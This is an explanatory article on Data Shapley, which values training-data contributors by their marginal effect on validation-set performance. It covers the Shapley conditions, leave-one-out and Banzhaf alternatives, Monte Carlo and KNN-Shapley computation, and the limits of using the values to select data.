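# Data Shapley and the use of validation sets to value training-data contributors

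## What is Data Shapley, and what does the validation set do in it?

Data Shapley is a method for dividing the credit for a machine-learning model's performance among the people or organisations whose data trained it. It uses the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among a group of players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the rule to training data in *What is your data worth?*, which named the method and tested it on medical records and images. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) also applied it to training data in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, but worked mostly on making it practical to compute. Both versions give each contributor a number that depends on how well various models perform on a validation set, which is a set of examples that someone chose beforehand.

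Both papers deal with supervised learning, in which a computer builds a model from examples that pair an input with the right output, such as a patient's medical history and whether the patient developed heart disease. The model then predicts the output for new inputs. The examples make up the training set, and the procedure that turns them into a model is the learning algorithm. The model's builders test it on examples that they kept out of training, which here form two separate sets. The valuator (whoever runs the valuation) uses scores on the validation set to work out what each contributor's data is worth, and uses the test set only to check those values once they are final.

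Ghorbani and Zou used both a validation set and a test set in an experiment on skin lesions. They trained a classifier for seven kinds of lesion on 1,155 images from a Google image search, many of them presumably mislabelled or irrelevant. They valued each image by its effect on accuracy over a validation set of 400 images that experts had taken and labelled. They then removed the images with negative values, gave higher-valued images more weight, and retrained. Accuracy on a test set of 400 other expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Ghorbani and Zou, like many authors, also call the validation set a "test set".

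In Data Shapley, a data value makes sense only relative to a training set D, a learning algorithm, and a performance score V. The training set comes from n contributors, each of whom may supply anything from one example to a whole hospital's records. Any subset S of the contributors is called a coalition, and V(S) is the score of a model trained on only that coalition's data. Because V assigns a number to every coalition, it is usually called a utility function. In the simplest case, V(S) is the percentage of validation examples that the model gets right.

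The validation set is used to compute the score V, the only part of the formula that reflects the model's purpose. The formula ignores what the records cost to collect, how private they are and how carefully anyone checked them, except where these affect the score. Ghorbani and Zou accept that data therefore has no universal value. They argue that the value of a patient's record should change if the task changes from predicting whether someone will develop heart disease to predicting the age at which it starts.

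### The formula

The Data Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of contributors in S.

The part in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to a coalition, which is the score of a model trained on the coalition's data plus i's, minus the score of a model trained on the coalition's data alone. C(n−1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S| that exclude i, so dividing by it averages the marginal contributions within each size. There are n possible sizes, from 0 to n−1, and the factor 1/n averages over them. Each size therefore has equal weight, regardless of how many coalitions it contains.

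Jia and colleagues give an equivalent interpretation that is easier to picture. The data arrives in a random order, and each contributor is credited with the improvement that its data brings on arrival. φᵢ is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained his rule in the same way, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Under either interpretation, the number of models to train doubles with each new contributor, so in practice valuators estimate the values.

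### Three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals pool their records to train a model that diagnoses a disease. Hospitals A and B treat younger patients, and hospital C treats older ones. Half the patients in the validation set are younger and half are older. With no records, the best the model can do is give the more common diagnosis every time, which is right in 60% of cases. Records from A or B add 10 percentage points of accuracy, but having both adds no more than having one, because they treat the same kind of patient. Records from C add 15 points, regardless of which other hospitals take part. With records from all three, the model's accuracy is 85%.

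Three hospitals can join in six orders. The table gives the points that each hospital adds on joining.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The formula gives the same answer by averaging A's contributions within each coalition size, then across sizes. A adds 10 points to the empty coalition. It adds nothing to B alone and 10 points to C alone, for an average of 5. It adds nothing to B and C together. The mean of 10, 5 and 0 is 5.

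### The conditions behind it

The case for scoring contributors with this formula is that it meets four conditions, and no other formula meets all four.

A contributor whose data doesn't change the score of any coalition it joins gets zero. This rule would apply to a hospital that sent in blank forms. It doesn't apply to B, which adds nothing once A has joined but adds 10 points when A is absent. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) states a slightly stronger version, in which a contributor that adds the same amount to every coalition gets exactly that amount, which is why C gets 15.

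Under symmetry, two contributors who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same value, as A and B do. The condition depends only on effects on the score, so A and B would still get 5 each if B had copied A's records. This has led to proposals to revise symmetry, and *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) explores what happens without it.

Additivity is the property most closely tied to the validation set. If a score is the sum of two scores, a contributor's value must be the sum of its values under each. Suppose the hospitals' validation set is split into its two halves, younger and older patients. The younger patients account for 10 points of the total gain, of which A and B get 5 each and C gets nothing. The older patients account for 15, all of which go to C. Adding the two halves gives values of 5, 5 and 15 again. Ghorbani and Zou apply the same split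 to single examples. Most performance scores are sums over the validation set, so credit can be divided separately for each validation example, and a contributor's final value is the total of its shares. Contributors get no credit for improving predictions for a kind of patient missing from the validation set, which is why *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) describes the values as sensitive to the choice of set.

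Sim, Xu and Low note in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning* that additivity lets a valuator compute values separately on two validation sets held on different servers and then add up the results, without bringing the examples together.

The fourth condition, efficiency, is that the values add up to the whole gain, V(D) − V(∅), the score of the model trained on everybody's data less the score with no data. For the hospitals that is 85 − 60 = 25 points, and 5 + 5 + 15 = 25. It holds because in any one order of joining, the successive improvements climb from 60 to 85 with no gaps and no overlaps, and an average of sums that all equal 25 is 25. (Papers that write the total simply as V(D) are counting from an empty coalition worth zero, as Jia and colleagues do.)

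Efficiency makes the values usable for payment. If the model earns the hospitals money, A and B each get a fifth and C gets three-fifths, which adds up to the full amount. Jia and colleagues call this condition group rationality, because a rational group would expect to share out everything it earned together.

### Leave-one-out and the semivalues

A much simpler way to score a contributor is leave-one-out, which removes its data from the full training set, retrains the model, and measures how far the model's score falls, or V(D) − V(D without i). For hospitals A, B and C, this gives 0, 0 and 15 points. Without A, the model still has B's younger patients and stays at 85%, and the same is true without B. Without C, it drops to 70%.

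The two rules differ because leave-one-out only measures what a contributor adds when everyone else is already present. A and B then make each other redundant, so leave-one-out misses the 10 points the model loses when both are removed. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which A arrives before B, so it splits the 10 points between them. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) gives the general result. If m training examples all cover the same kind of case, and covering it is worth a given amount, each example's Shapley value is that amount divided by m, while leave-one-out gives each one zero whenever m is two or more. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with two copyright owners whose works are nearly identical. Either could withdraw and the model would hardly change, so both score close to zero under leave-one-out.

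The same contrast appears in an older example from economics, which Shapley used. Each player owns one glove, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. If there are two right gloves and one left, competition drives the price of right gloves to zero, and the owner of the left glove keeps the whole dollar. Leave-one-out gives the same result. The Shapley value instead gives the left glove's owner two-thirds of a dollar and each right glove's owner a sixth. Shapley saw the sixths as some credit for the bargaining power of the more numerous side.

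If A's contract is up for renewal and B's is secure, leave-one-out is right to value A's records at zero for the buyer. But it measures contribution badly. If the hospitals had a fourth partner, D, that sent only blank forms, leave-one-out would value D at zero, the same as A and B. Sim and colleagues list a condition, strict desirability, that rules this out. If one contributor adds more than another to some coalition and never adds less to any, the first must get the higher value.

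With large training sets, leave-one-out has this problem for nearly every contributor, because adding one example to thousands barely changes the score. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) flipped a tenth of the labels in sets of 200 training examples, then compared the marginal contributions of mislabeled and correctly labeled examples at each coalition size. The two groups differed clearly in small coalitions, but in coalitions of more than 150 examples, Kwon and Zou could not tell them apart on any of their four datasets. Leave-one-out uses only the largest coalition.

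Kwon and Zou also concluded that if the signal is in the small coalitions, a valuation method should give these more weight than the Shapley value does. The method they proposed is a semivalue, which is a weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition. The Shapley value is a semivalue that gives each size the same total weight, and leave-one-out is one that puts all its weight on the largest size. The Banzhaf value, another semivalue, gives every coalition the same weight. Wang and Jia recommend it because its rankings are less affected by the randomness of training.

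For the three hospitals, the Banzhaf values happen to equal the Shapley values of 5, 5 and 15. They differ if D is replaced by a third hospital for younger patients. Each hospital then helps only the quarter of coalitions that contain neither of the other two, so its Banzhaf value is 2.5 points. That leaves 2.5 of the 10 points unassigned, whereas the Shapley value assigns all 10 by giving each hospital 3⅓.

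Every semivalue meets the first three conditions, and Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, showed that the Shapley value is the only one that also meets the fourth, efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou state that zero value, symmetry and additivity fix the formula up to a constant, but without efficiency infinitely many rules meet these conditions. They also fault leave-one-out for breaking the three conditions, but it meets them all. Removing a useless contributor changes nothing, removing either of two interchangeable contributors has the same effect, and the effects of a removal add up over the validation examples. The mistake may arise because Shapley also had three conditions, but the first, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, covers both efficiency and useless players.

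How much efficiency matters is in dispute. Kwon and Zou think it is inessential in machine learning. Accuracy is not money, and someone looking for bad data needs only the ranking, which stays the same if every value is multiplied by ten. Dubey and colleagues, though interested in semivalues for other reasons, called efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, and paying contributors is fair division. A valuator could rescale any rule's values to fit the money available, as Sim and colleagues allow, but the rescaled values would lose additivity, and rescaling cannot fix a rule that misses part of the gain. For example, rescaled leave-one-out would pay C everything. On the younger half of the validation set, the leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 0, and no multiplier can turn those into a division of 10 points.

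### What the scores are for

Jia and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, in which patients submit part of their medical records and analysts pay to train models on them. They needed a way to distribute the money to the patients. A more recent paper, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), also uses Shapley values to divide value among several suppliers of data for large language models. Ghorbani and Zou also begin with compensation, but they write in their discussion that they do not propose paying people exactly according to their data's Shapley values. They consider the method more useful for the insight it offers, and say that it leaves out privacy and personal association, among other things.

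The second use is data cleaning. A mislabelled example should lower the score on average, so it should rank near the bottom. Ghorbani and Zou flipped the labels on 600 of 3,000 training examples for a spam filter, ranked all 3,000 by value and inspected them from the bottom up. They found the flipped examples with far fewer inspections than random order required, while ranking by leave-one-out did about as badly as random order.

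The third is acquisition, or deciding what data to collect next. They used records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict cancers. They valued 1,000 patients, trained a second model to estimate a patient's value from the record, and used it to rank 2,000 candidates not yet included. Adding the top-ranked candidates first improved the predictions faster than adding candidates at random.

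Ghorbani and Zou also valued the 22 health centres that had gathered the records in the same database, and for colon cancer the Nottingham centre got a clearly negative value. They suspected the cause was age, which was the strongest predictor of the disease in the general population but did not differ significantly between Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis. A negative value gives someone cleaning a dataset a useful reason to look closer, but if a payment scheme applied the formula literally, Nottingham would have to pay the other centres for having taken part.

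## How are the scores computed?

Computing exact values for the 22 health centres would have required training about four million models, one for every possible coalition of centres. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated the values from random samples, and almost everyone who uses Data Shapley does something similar.

The exact formula needs V(S), the validation score of the model trained on S, for every coalition S. Training does not use the validation set, and the final arithmetic uses it only through these scores.

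The number of coalitions to score makes the computation difficult. Each contributor is either in or out, so n contributors can form 2ⁿ coalitions. That means eight scores for three hospitals, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. For 1,000 patients valued individually, the number of scores has 302 digits.

### Sampling random orders

Ghorbani and Zou's main method, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, relies on the random-order interpretation of the formula. ("Monte Carlo" is the usual name for estimating an average from random draws.) The valuator does the following:

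1. Train a model on everyone's data and score it on the validation set.
2. Draw a random order of contributors, and start from the score with no data.
3. Add the first contributor's data, train a model, score it on the validation set, and credit the contributor with the change in score.
4. Do the same for the next contributor, training on all the data added so far.
5. When the score comes within a set tolerance of the full-data score, stop training and credit everyone left in the order with zero.
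6. Draw a new order and repeat until each contributor's average credit settles down.

Suppose the first order for the three hospitals is A, C, B. Adding A's records raises the score from 60% to 70%, and then adding C's raises it to 85%, which is the full-data score. So B gets zero for this round without any more training.

The tolerance in step 5 also depends on the validation set, because the same model would score slightly differently on another sample of patients. Ghorbani and Zou measure this variation by scoring one model on many random resamples of the validation set, and they treat differences smaller than the variation as noise. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the score typically varies by about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 validation examples and 3.6 with 100. A small validation set therefore leads to earlier stopping and more zeros for contributors late in the order.

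Ghorbani and Zou checked the estimates against exact values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, and the correlations were between 0.984 and 0.995. These results support the method but are weak evidence of its accuracy on datasets of thousands of points, where nobody can compute the exact values. For larger datasets, they could only compare estimates with one another. When they trained models for only the first quarter of each order, the resulting ranking of the data points had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

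Gradient Shapley, a faster variant, replaces retraining with a single pass through the data. Each example changes the model slightly, and the example's credit is the resulting change in validation score. This reduces the training needed, but the model must still be scored after every example. Gradient Shapley's values agreed well with the main method's for logistic regression on synthetic data (correlations of 0.9 or more), but less well for photographs of clothes (0.62) and flowers (0.57).

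### How many samples are enough?

Ghorbani and Zou stop when the averages look settled. Jia and colleagues give the number of random orders that guarantees a chosen accuracy:

(2r²n / ε²) × log(2n / δ)

Here r is the range of the score, which is 1 for accuracy. The permitted error, ε, is the square root of the summed squared errors of all n values, and δ is the permitted chance that the error exceeds ε. Suppose there are 100 contributors and the target is a typical error of one percentage point for each, with 95% confidence. Then ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, and the formula gives about 166,000 orders, or 16.6 million models. That many orders is enough even in the worst case, and real scores usually need fewer.

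Jia and colleagues then looked for ways to train fewer models by making stronger assumptions. The table shows how the number of models grows with n, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | What it assumes | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | Nothing | 2ⁿ |
| Random orders | Scores have a limited range | n² log n |
| Group testing | Scores have a limited range | n (log n)² |
| Compressive sampling | Extra data never lowers the score, and few values stand out | n log log n |
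| Equal split | No single example changes the model much | 1 |

In group testing, the valuator trains each model on a random coalition and uses the model's score to compare every contributor inside the coalition with every contributor outside it. These comparisons give estimates of the differences between contributors' values. Because the values must add up to the total gain, the valuator can then estimate each value from the differences.

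Compressive sampling needs even less computation, but its first assumption rules out harmful data, and finding harmful data is one of the main reasons to compute the values. Jia and colleagues proved that when a learning algorithm is stable, meaning that removing any one example barely affects its predictions, the gap between any two examples' values shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. For a stable algorithm with enough data, dividing the gain equally is therefore a good approximation.

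All these counts assume that training takes most of the computation. Some models can learn from new data without retraining from scratch, so the valuator can work through a whole order in one training run. Sampling random orders then takes only about n log n training runs, but still n² log n evaluations on the validation set.

### KNN-Shapley

The valuator can compute exact Shapley values for a K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier without training anything. The classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case using the labels of the K most similar ones. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) derived a short formula for the Shapley values of the classifier's training data, now known as KNN-Shapley.

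The derivation handles one validation example at a time. A coalition's score is the number of its K members nearest to that example that have the right label, divided by K. The N training examples are numbered by distance from the validation example, starting with the nearest. The derivation compares consecutive examples i and i + 1 by adding each separately to any coalition that contains neither. If K or more of the coalition's members are nearer than i, adding either example changes nothing. If fewer than K are nearer, either example would take one of the K places, and the two resulting scores differ by 1/K if one label is right and the other wrong.

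So the difference between the two values depends on how often fewer than K nearer examples are present. There are i − 1 nearer examples, so in a random order of joining, the pair is equally likely to come first, second, and so on up to i-th among them. The chance that fewer than K come before it is therefore min(K, i)/i.

The farthest example, N, gets a place only if fewer than K others have already joined. The chance of that is K/N, and a right label then adds 1/K, so its value is 1/N if its label is right and 0 if not. From there the valuator works inwards:

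sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K × min(K, i)/i

where sᵢ is the value of example i, and cᵢ is 1 if its label matches the validation example's label and 0 if it doesn't.

Here is the calculation for five training examples and K = 2.

| Training example | Right label? | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (farthest) | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 + 1/2 × 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | No | 1/4 − 1/2 × 2/3 | −1/12 |
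| 2 | Yes | −1/12 + 1/2 × 2/2 | 5/12 |
| 1 (nearest) | Yes | 5/12 + 0 | 5/12 |

The values add up to the full-data score, which is 1 because the two nearest examples both have the right label. Leave-one-out would give examples 1 and 2 a half each and the rest nothing. The Shapley value also reflects coalitions that lack example 1 or 2, so example 3 loses credit for its wrong label and example 4 gains some.

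The valuator repeats this for each validation example and averages the results, which additivity allows. Most of the computation is sorting the training examples by distance, once per validation example. Jia and colleagues timed the calculation at 0.78 seconds per validation example for 60,000 training images and 203 seconds for 10 million. At the slower rate, exact values for 1,000 validation examples would take more than two days. An approximate search for the nearest neighbours cut the time for 10 million images to 44 seconds per validation example. According to *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), other researchers have called KNN-Shapley the most practical method for large datasets.

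*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) later corrected the score. The original divides by K even when a coalition has fewer than K members, so with K = 2 a lone example with the right label scores a half, although a classifier with only that example would give that label a probability of 1. Wang and Jia divide by the number of neighbours actually present, and give the empty coalition the score of a random guess. With two possible labels, the five values become 0.37, 0.37, −0.26, 0.20 and −0.18, from nearest to farthest. Example 5 now has a negative value because its label is wrong, and the values sum to 0.5, the gain over guessing. The calculation is as fast as before. The practical benefit was small. When Wang and Jia flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the data as mislabelled, the correction helped on 7 of 13 datasets and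 made no difference on the other 6.

KNN-Shapley satisfies all four Shapley conditions, but its values are for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and most people valuing data want values for a different model. Jia and colleagues defend the substitution by showing that the classifier's accuracy was close to that of logistic regression when it ran on features from a neural network. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar values. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 health centres for ten cancers under both kinds of model, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.32 and was negative for one cancer.

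Jia and colleagues' exact method also takes more computation when the classifier or the contributors are more complicated. If the classifier gives nearer neighbours more weight, its running time grows as Nᴷ, a case that *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) addresses. If each of M contributors holds many examples, the running time grows as Mᴷ.

Adding up the values of each contributor's examples doesn't avoid this problem. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model works only if it has seen both x₁ and x₂. One contributor holds x₁, another holds x₂, and a third holds two copies of x₂. As in the market with one left glove and two right gloves, the first contributor's Shapley value is 2/3 and the others' are 1/6 each. Adding up the values of single examples would give the third contributor twice as much as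 the second, although the extra copy is useless.

### Training noise and different weights

The sampling guarantees assume that each score V(S) is a fixed number. For a neural network, the validation score usually varies between training runs on the same coalition, because training starts from random initial weights and processes the data in random batches.

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia measured how much the randomness of training affects the scores. They picked coalitions of handwritten digits and, for each one, trained 50 models with one extra image and 50 without it. The image's effect was about a tenth the size of the variation between runs, whether the coalition was small or large, so it would take about 100 repeats per coalition to average the noise down to the size of the effect. When they computed Shapley values for 20 images several times, the rankings from different runs were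 practically unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06.

To compare how well semivalues withstand this noise, they calculate the smallest total disturbance to the scores that could reverse the ranking of two clearly different examples. If the examples differ by at least τ, on average, at every coalition size, this limit is τ for leave-one-out, at most τ(n − 1) for the Shapley value, and τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue. With 20 examples, the limits are τ, at most 19τ, and 512τ. The Banzhaf limit grows exponentially with n, but there are 2ⁿ scores to disturb, so the total noise grows at a similar rate. The Banzhaf ranking is therefore safe if the typical error in a score is below τ/2, however many examples there are.

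The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. The valuator trains models on random coalitions, then subtracts the average score of the coalitions without a contributor from the average score of those with it. For hospital A, the four coalitions with A score 70, 70, 85 and 85, and the four without it score 60, 70, 75 and 85. The averages are 77.5 and 72.5, so A's value is 5. Every model counts towards every contributor's value, so for a given error in each value, the number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Wang and Jia proved that no other semivalue allows models to be reused in this way.

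Kwon and Zou designed Beta Shapley for a separate problem, the fading signal in large coalitions, which arises even when training has no randomness, as with the logistic regression they used. Its two settings shift weight between small and large coalitions. Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value, and Beta(1,16) is closer to leave-one-out. With 200 examples, Beta(16,1) gives most weight to small coalitions, with a weighted average size of about 12 other examples, while the Shapley value spreads its weight evenly over sizes from 0 to 199. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally. Because most coalitions are of middling size, nearly all its weight falls on sizes between about 85 and 115.

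Both methods give up efficiency and keep the other three conditions. Whether the change improves the rankings depends on the model. Kwon and Zou searched for mislabelled examples in 15 datasets and scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the bad labels and flags fewer good ones. Beta(16,1) averaged 0.458, the Shapley value 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178.

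Wang and Jia ran a similar test with neural networks on 13 datasets. The Banzhaf value beat the Shapley value on nine but lost heavily on three, and its average F1 was slightly lower, at 0.336 against 0.348. They still concluded that it did best overall. On the three image datasets no method scored above 0.22, and flagging examples at random would get about 0.1. Their case for the Banzhaf value is stronger when they add the noise themselves. With clean scores, Beta(4,1) and Beta(16,1) did better at weighting examples for training, but as the noise increased the other methods got much worse and the Banzhaf value hardly changed.

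### Newer shortcuts

Two recent methods start from the fact that the values for different validation examples repeat much of the same work.

*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes values using only the training examples that affect a given prediction, called the support set. In a decision tree, for instance, these are the examples that end up in the same leaf as the example being predicted. A support set of 10 examples has 1,024 subsets whether the full dataset holds a thousand examples or a million, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the support set. Support sets for different validation examples overlap, so the method trains a model on each distinct subset once and reuses the score. Yang and colleagues proved that no correct method can train fewer models. A support set of 30 examples has about a billion subsets, so for larger support sets they use random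 sampling instead.

Leaving examples out saves computation without changing the scores only if those examples have no effect. With the five training examples above, a support set of the nearest two would give examples 1 and 2 scores of one half each and the others zero, the same scores as leave-one-out. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks for graph data, and warn that the approach depends on the model's design.

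*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network, the explainer, to predict the values. Given a new case and the main model's label for it, the explainer outputs a value for every training example at once, with no retraining. The score is the main model's confidence in its own label, so data can receive credit for making the model more confident in a wrong answer.

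Training the explainer still requires training the main model on many subsets. Sun and colleagues reduce this computation by stopping each training run early and treating groups of similar examples as single players. With 100 examples in ten groups, an exact calculation for one example requires 2¹⁹ coalitions (about half a million) instead of 2¹⁰⁰. They report that these changes made training the explainer more than 100 times faster in tests on image datasets.

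### What is still too expensive

Full retraining is feasible when there are few contributors. If a model takes an hour to train, exact values for ten organisations take 1,023 models, or about six weeks on one machine and a day on 43 machines. Estimating values for 22 contributors from 1,000 random orders takes at most 22,000 models. Ghorbani and Zou estimated values for 146 demographic groups in a training set of 60,000 hospital patients. The amount of data each contributor brings affects how long each model takes to train, but not the number of models to train. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues' method reduces the number of models further for whole datasets if a coalition's score depends on a single quantity, such as its number of examples.

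Valuing a million examples individually without truncation requires training a million models for each random order. At one second per model, that takes more than 11 days and gives one noisy estimate per example. KNN-Shapley can value 10 million examples, but only for a nearest-neighbour classifier. For a large neural network, the main alternative is to estimate the values during a single training run, which matters most for language models.

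## Does a high score mean the data is good?

When researchers deliberately damage some training examples, those examples usually get low Shapley values. The values are much less reliable for choosing among undamaged examples. In several tests on clean data, keeping the highest-valued examples worked no better than keeping examples at random.

### Data with known faults

Besides the spam filter, Ghorbani and Zou ran their test for wrong labels on two image datasets. They mislabelled 100 of 1,000 photographs of flowers in one and 100 of 1,000 pictures of shirts and T-shirts in the other. In all three tests they computed the values on a separate validation set of 1,000 examples, and ranking by Shapley value took the fewest inspections to find the wrong labels. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, but it was close to random order on the clothes and the spam.

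They also checked whether values fall as data gets worse. They trained a classifier on 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of fish, with random noise added to the pixels of 100 of them. The stronger the noise, the lower the average value of the noisy images compared with the clean ones. They repeated the test ten times at each noise level, with a different 100 images each time. These are averages, so some noisy images may still have ranked above clean ones.

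The UK Biobank experiments are closer to real use because nobody added faults to the data. The breast cancer training set had 500 patients who were diagnosed within two years of their visit and 500 who were not. The skin cancer training set had the same design. Each patient's record had 285 features. The models correctly predicted the outcome for 68.7% of held-out patients on breast cancer and 56.4% on skin cancer, where guessing would get 50%.

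Ghorbani and Zou valued the 1,000 training patients using a validation set of 1,000 others. They then removed patients from the training set, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy on a third group of 1,000. Removing the highest-valued patients first lowered accuracy, and removing the lowest-valued first raised it. So the ranking carried information about real, undamaged records.

A low value doesn't show that a record is wrong, though. Nottingham's data had a negative value for colon cancer, but there was no sign of careless record-keeping. Ghorbani and Zou only hypothesize that the ages of its patients explain the value.

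The evidence for it is thin. The training set for colon cancer had 3,180 patients, or about 145 per centre, and a test on so few people can easily miss a real age difference between those with and without a diagnosis. The values also depended on the model. For colon cancer, the correlation between the centres' rankings under logistic regression and under the random forest that produced Nottingham's score was only 0.47.

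In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued face photographs for a model that classifies gender. Only 21% of the people in the training set were women, while the validation set was balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative value was of a man, and the fifth with the highest values were of women. Men's photographs probably scored lower because the training set already had plenty of them, not because they were worse.

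### The same scores in two different situations

A buyer with a limited budget usually keeps the contributors or examples with the highest values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that this method can do no better than guessing unless something more is known about the utility function.

Their example has three contributors and a validation set with equal numbers of three kinds of case. In the first situation, each contributor has data on a different kind. In the second, contributors 1 and 2 have data on the same two kinds, and contributor 3 has data on the third. The table gives the share of validation cases that a model gets right.

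| Training data from | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each contributor | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second situation, contributor 3 adds a third to every coalition, so its value is a third. Contributors 1 and 2 split the remaining two-thirds equally. A buyer who can afford only two contributors can pick any pair in the first situation, but in the second should avoid pairing 1 with 2. Someone who has only the Shapley values can't tell which situation they are in.

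The problem arises because the Shapley value reduces many coalition scores to one value per contributor. Three contributors have seven coalition scores reduced to three values, and with 20 contributors, more than a million scores become 20 values.

In their proof, Wang and colleagues change the scores in a way that leaves every Shapley value the same. They choose a group of two or more contributors and add a fixed bonus to the score of every coalition that contains exactly one member of the group. In any order of joining, the first member to arrive gains the bonus and the second loses it. No other contributor's arrival changes the bonus. Each member is as likely to arrive first as second, so the gains and losses cancel on average. The second situation in the table is the first one plus a bonus of 1/3 for the group of contributors 1 and 2.

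By adding such bonuses, Wang and colleagues can take any list of values for three or more contributors, and any two different coalitions, and build two utility functions that both produce those values. Under one, the first coalition scores at least as high as the second. Under the other, it scores lower. (The coalitions can't be the empty one or the full one.)

They conclude that if a rule uses only Data Shapley values to decide which of two coalitions is better, its worst-case chance of being right when the first is at least as good and its worst-case chance of being right when the second is better add up to at most 1. A coin toss already gets a half on each. The same limit holds for leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

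This is a worst-case result that covers even utility functions no learning algorithm would produce. The proof also adds bonuses of any size, whereas accuracy can't exceed 100%. With that limit, the values can sometimes determine how every coalition scores. For example, if accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and one of three contributors has a value of 1 while the others have 0, every coalition with that contributor must score 1 and every coalition without it must score 0. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to show how well the scores select real data.

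### A fair share and a good choice

People often claim both that a Shapley value is a fair share of a gain the group has already made and that Shapley values predict which data to keep. The theorem affects only the second claim. A third each is the right division in both situations if one accepts the four conditions behind the formula.

Different numbers for the three hospitals show that Shapley values can be valid shares of a gain but a poor guide to which data to keep. Suppose records from A or B add 18 points instead of 10, still with no benefit from having both, and records from C add 8 instead of 15. The Shapley values are then 9, 9 and 8, which satisfy all four conditions as shares of the 26-point gain. But a buyer who keeps the two highest-valued hospitals gets A and B, whose records duplicate each other, and a model that is right 78% of the time. A and C together would give 86%.

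Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, that a score can be fair without being good for selection. Symmetry gives identical data identical values. This suits a payment scheme, but it is a drawback when a buyer takes the highest-scoring examples, because identical examples get chosen together.

A consortium could reasonably use Shapley values to divide last year's revenue but be wrong to use the same values to decide whose contract to renew.

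### When the ranking does work

Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which keeping the highest-valued data is the best possible choice.

High Data Shapley values identify good data in a mixture of clean and bad examples if swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the validation score, whatever other data is present. The clean examples then have the highest values, because each adds at least as much as any bad example to every coalition. If there are k clean examples, they are also the best k to keep, because replacing bad examples with clean ones never lowers the score. This explains the results with wrong labels and noisy images. The guarantee only covers keeping exactly k examples, so it doesn't help a buyer who can afford only half of the clean ones.

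The second condition covers every size of selection. It requires a "monotonically transformed modular" utility function, which has the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the examples i in S, each wᵢ is a fixed weight, and f is an increasing function. In other words, each example has a fixed strength, the strengths add up, and a higher total never gives a lower score. The example with the greatest weight then has the highest Shapley value, and so on down the list.

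The second situation in the table breaks this condition. On its own, contributor 2 scores higher than contributor 3, so it would need the greater weight. But contributor 3 scores higher than contributor 2 when each is combined with contributor 1, so contributor 3 would also need the greater weight.

Some real models meet the condition, at least for one validation example at a time. In a kernel classifier, each training example adds weight to its own label, with more weight if it is more similar to the new case, and the classifier picks the label with the larger total. Whether it gets one validation example right therefore depends only on whether the correct label has the larger total. But a training example's weight differs from one validation example to another, so in general no single set of weights works for many of them at once.

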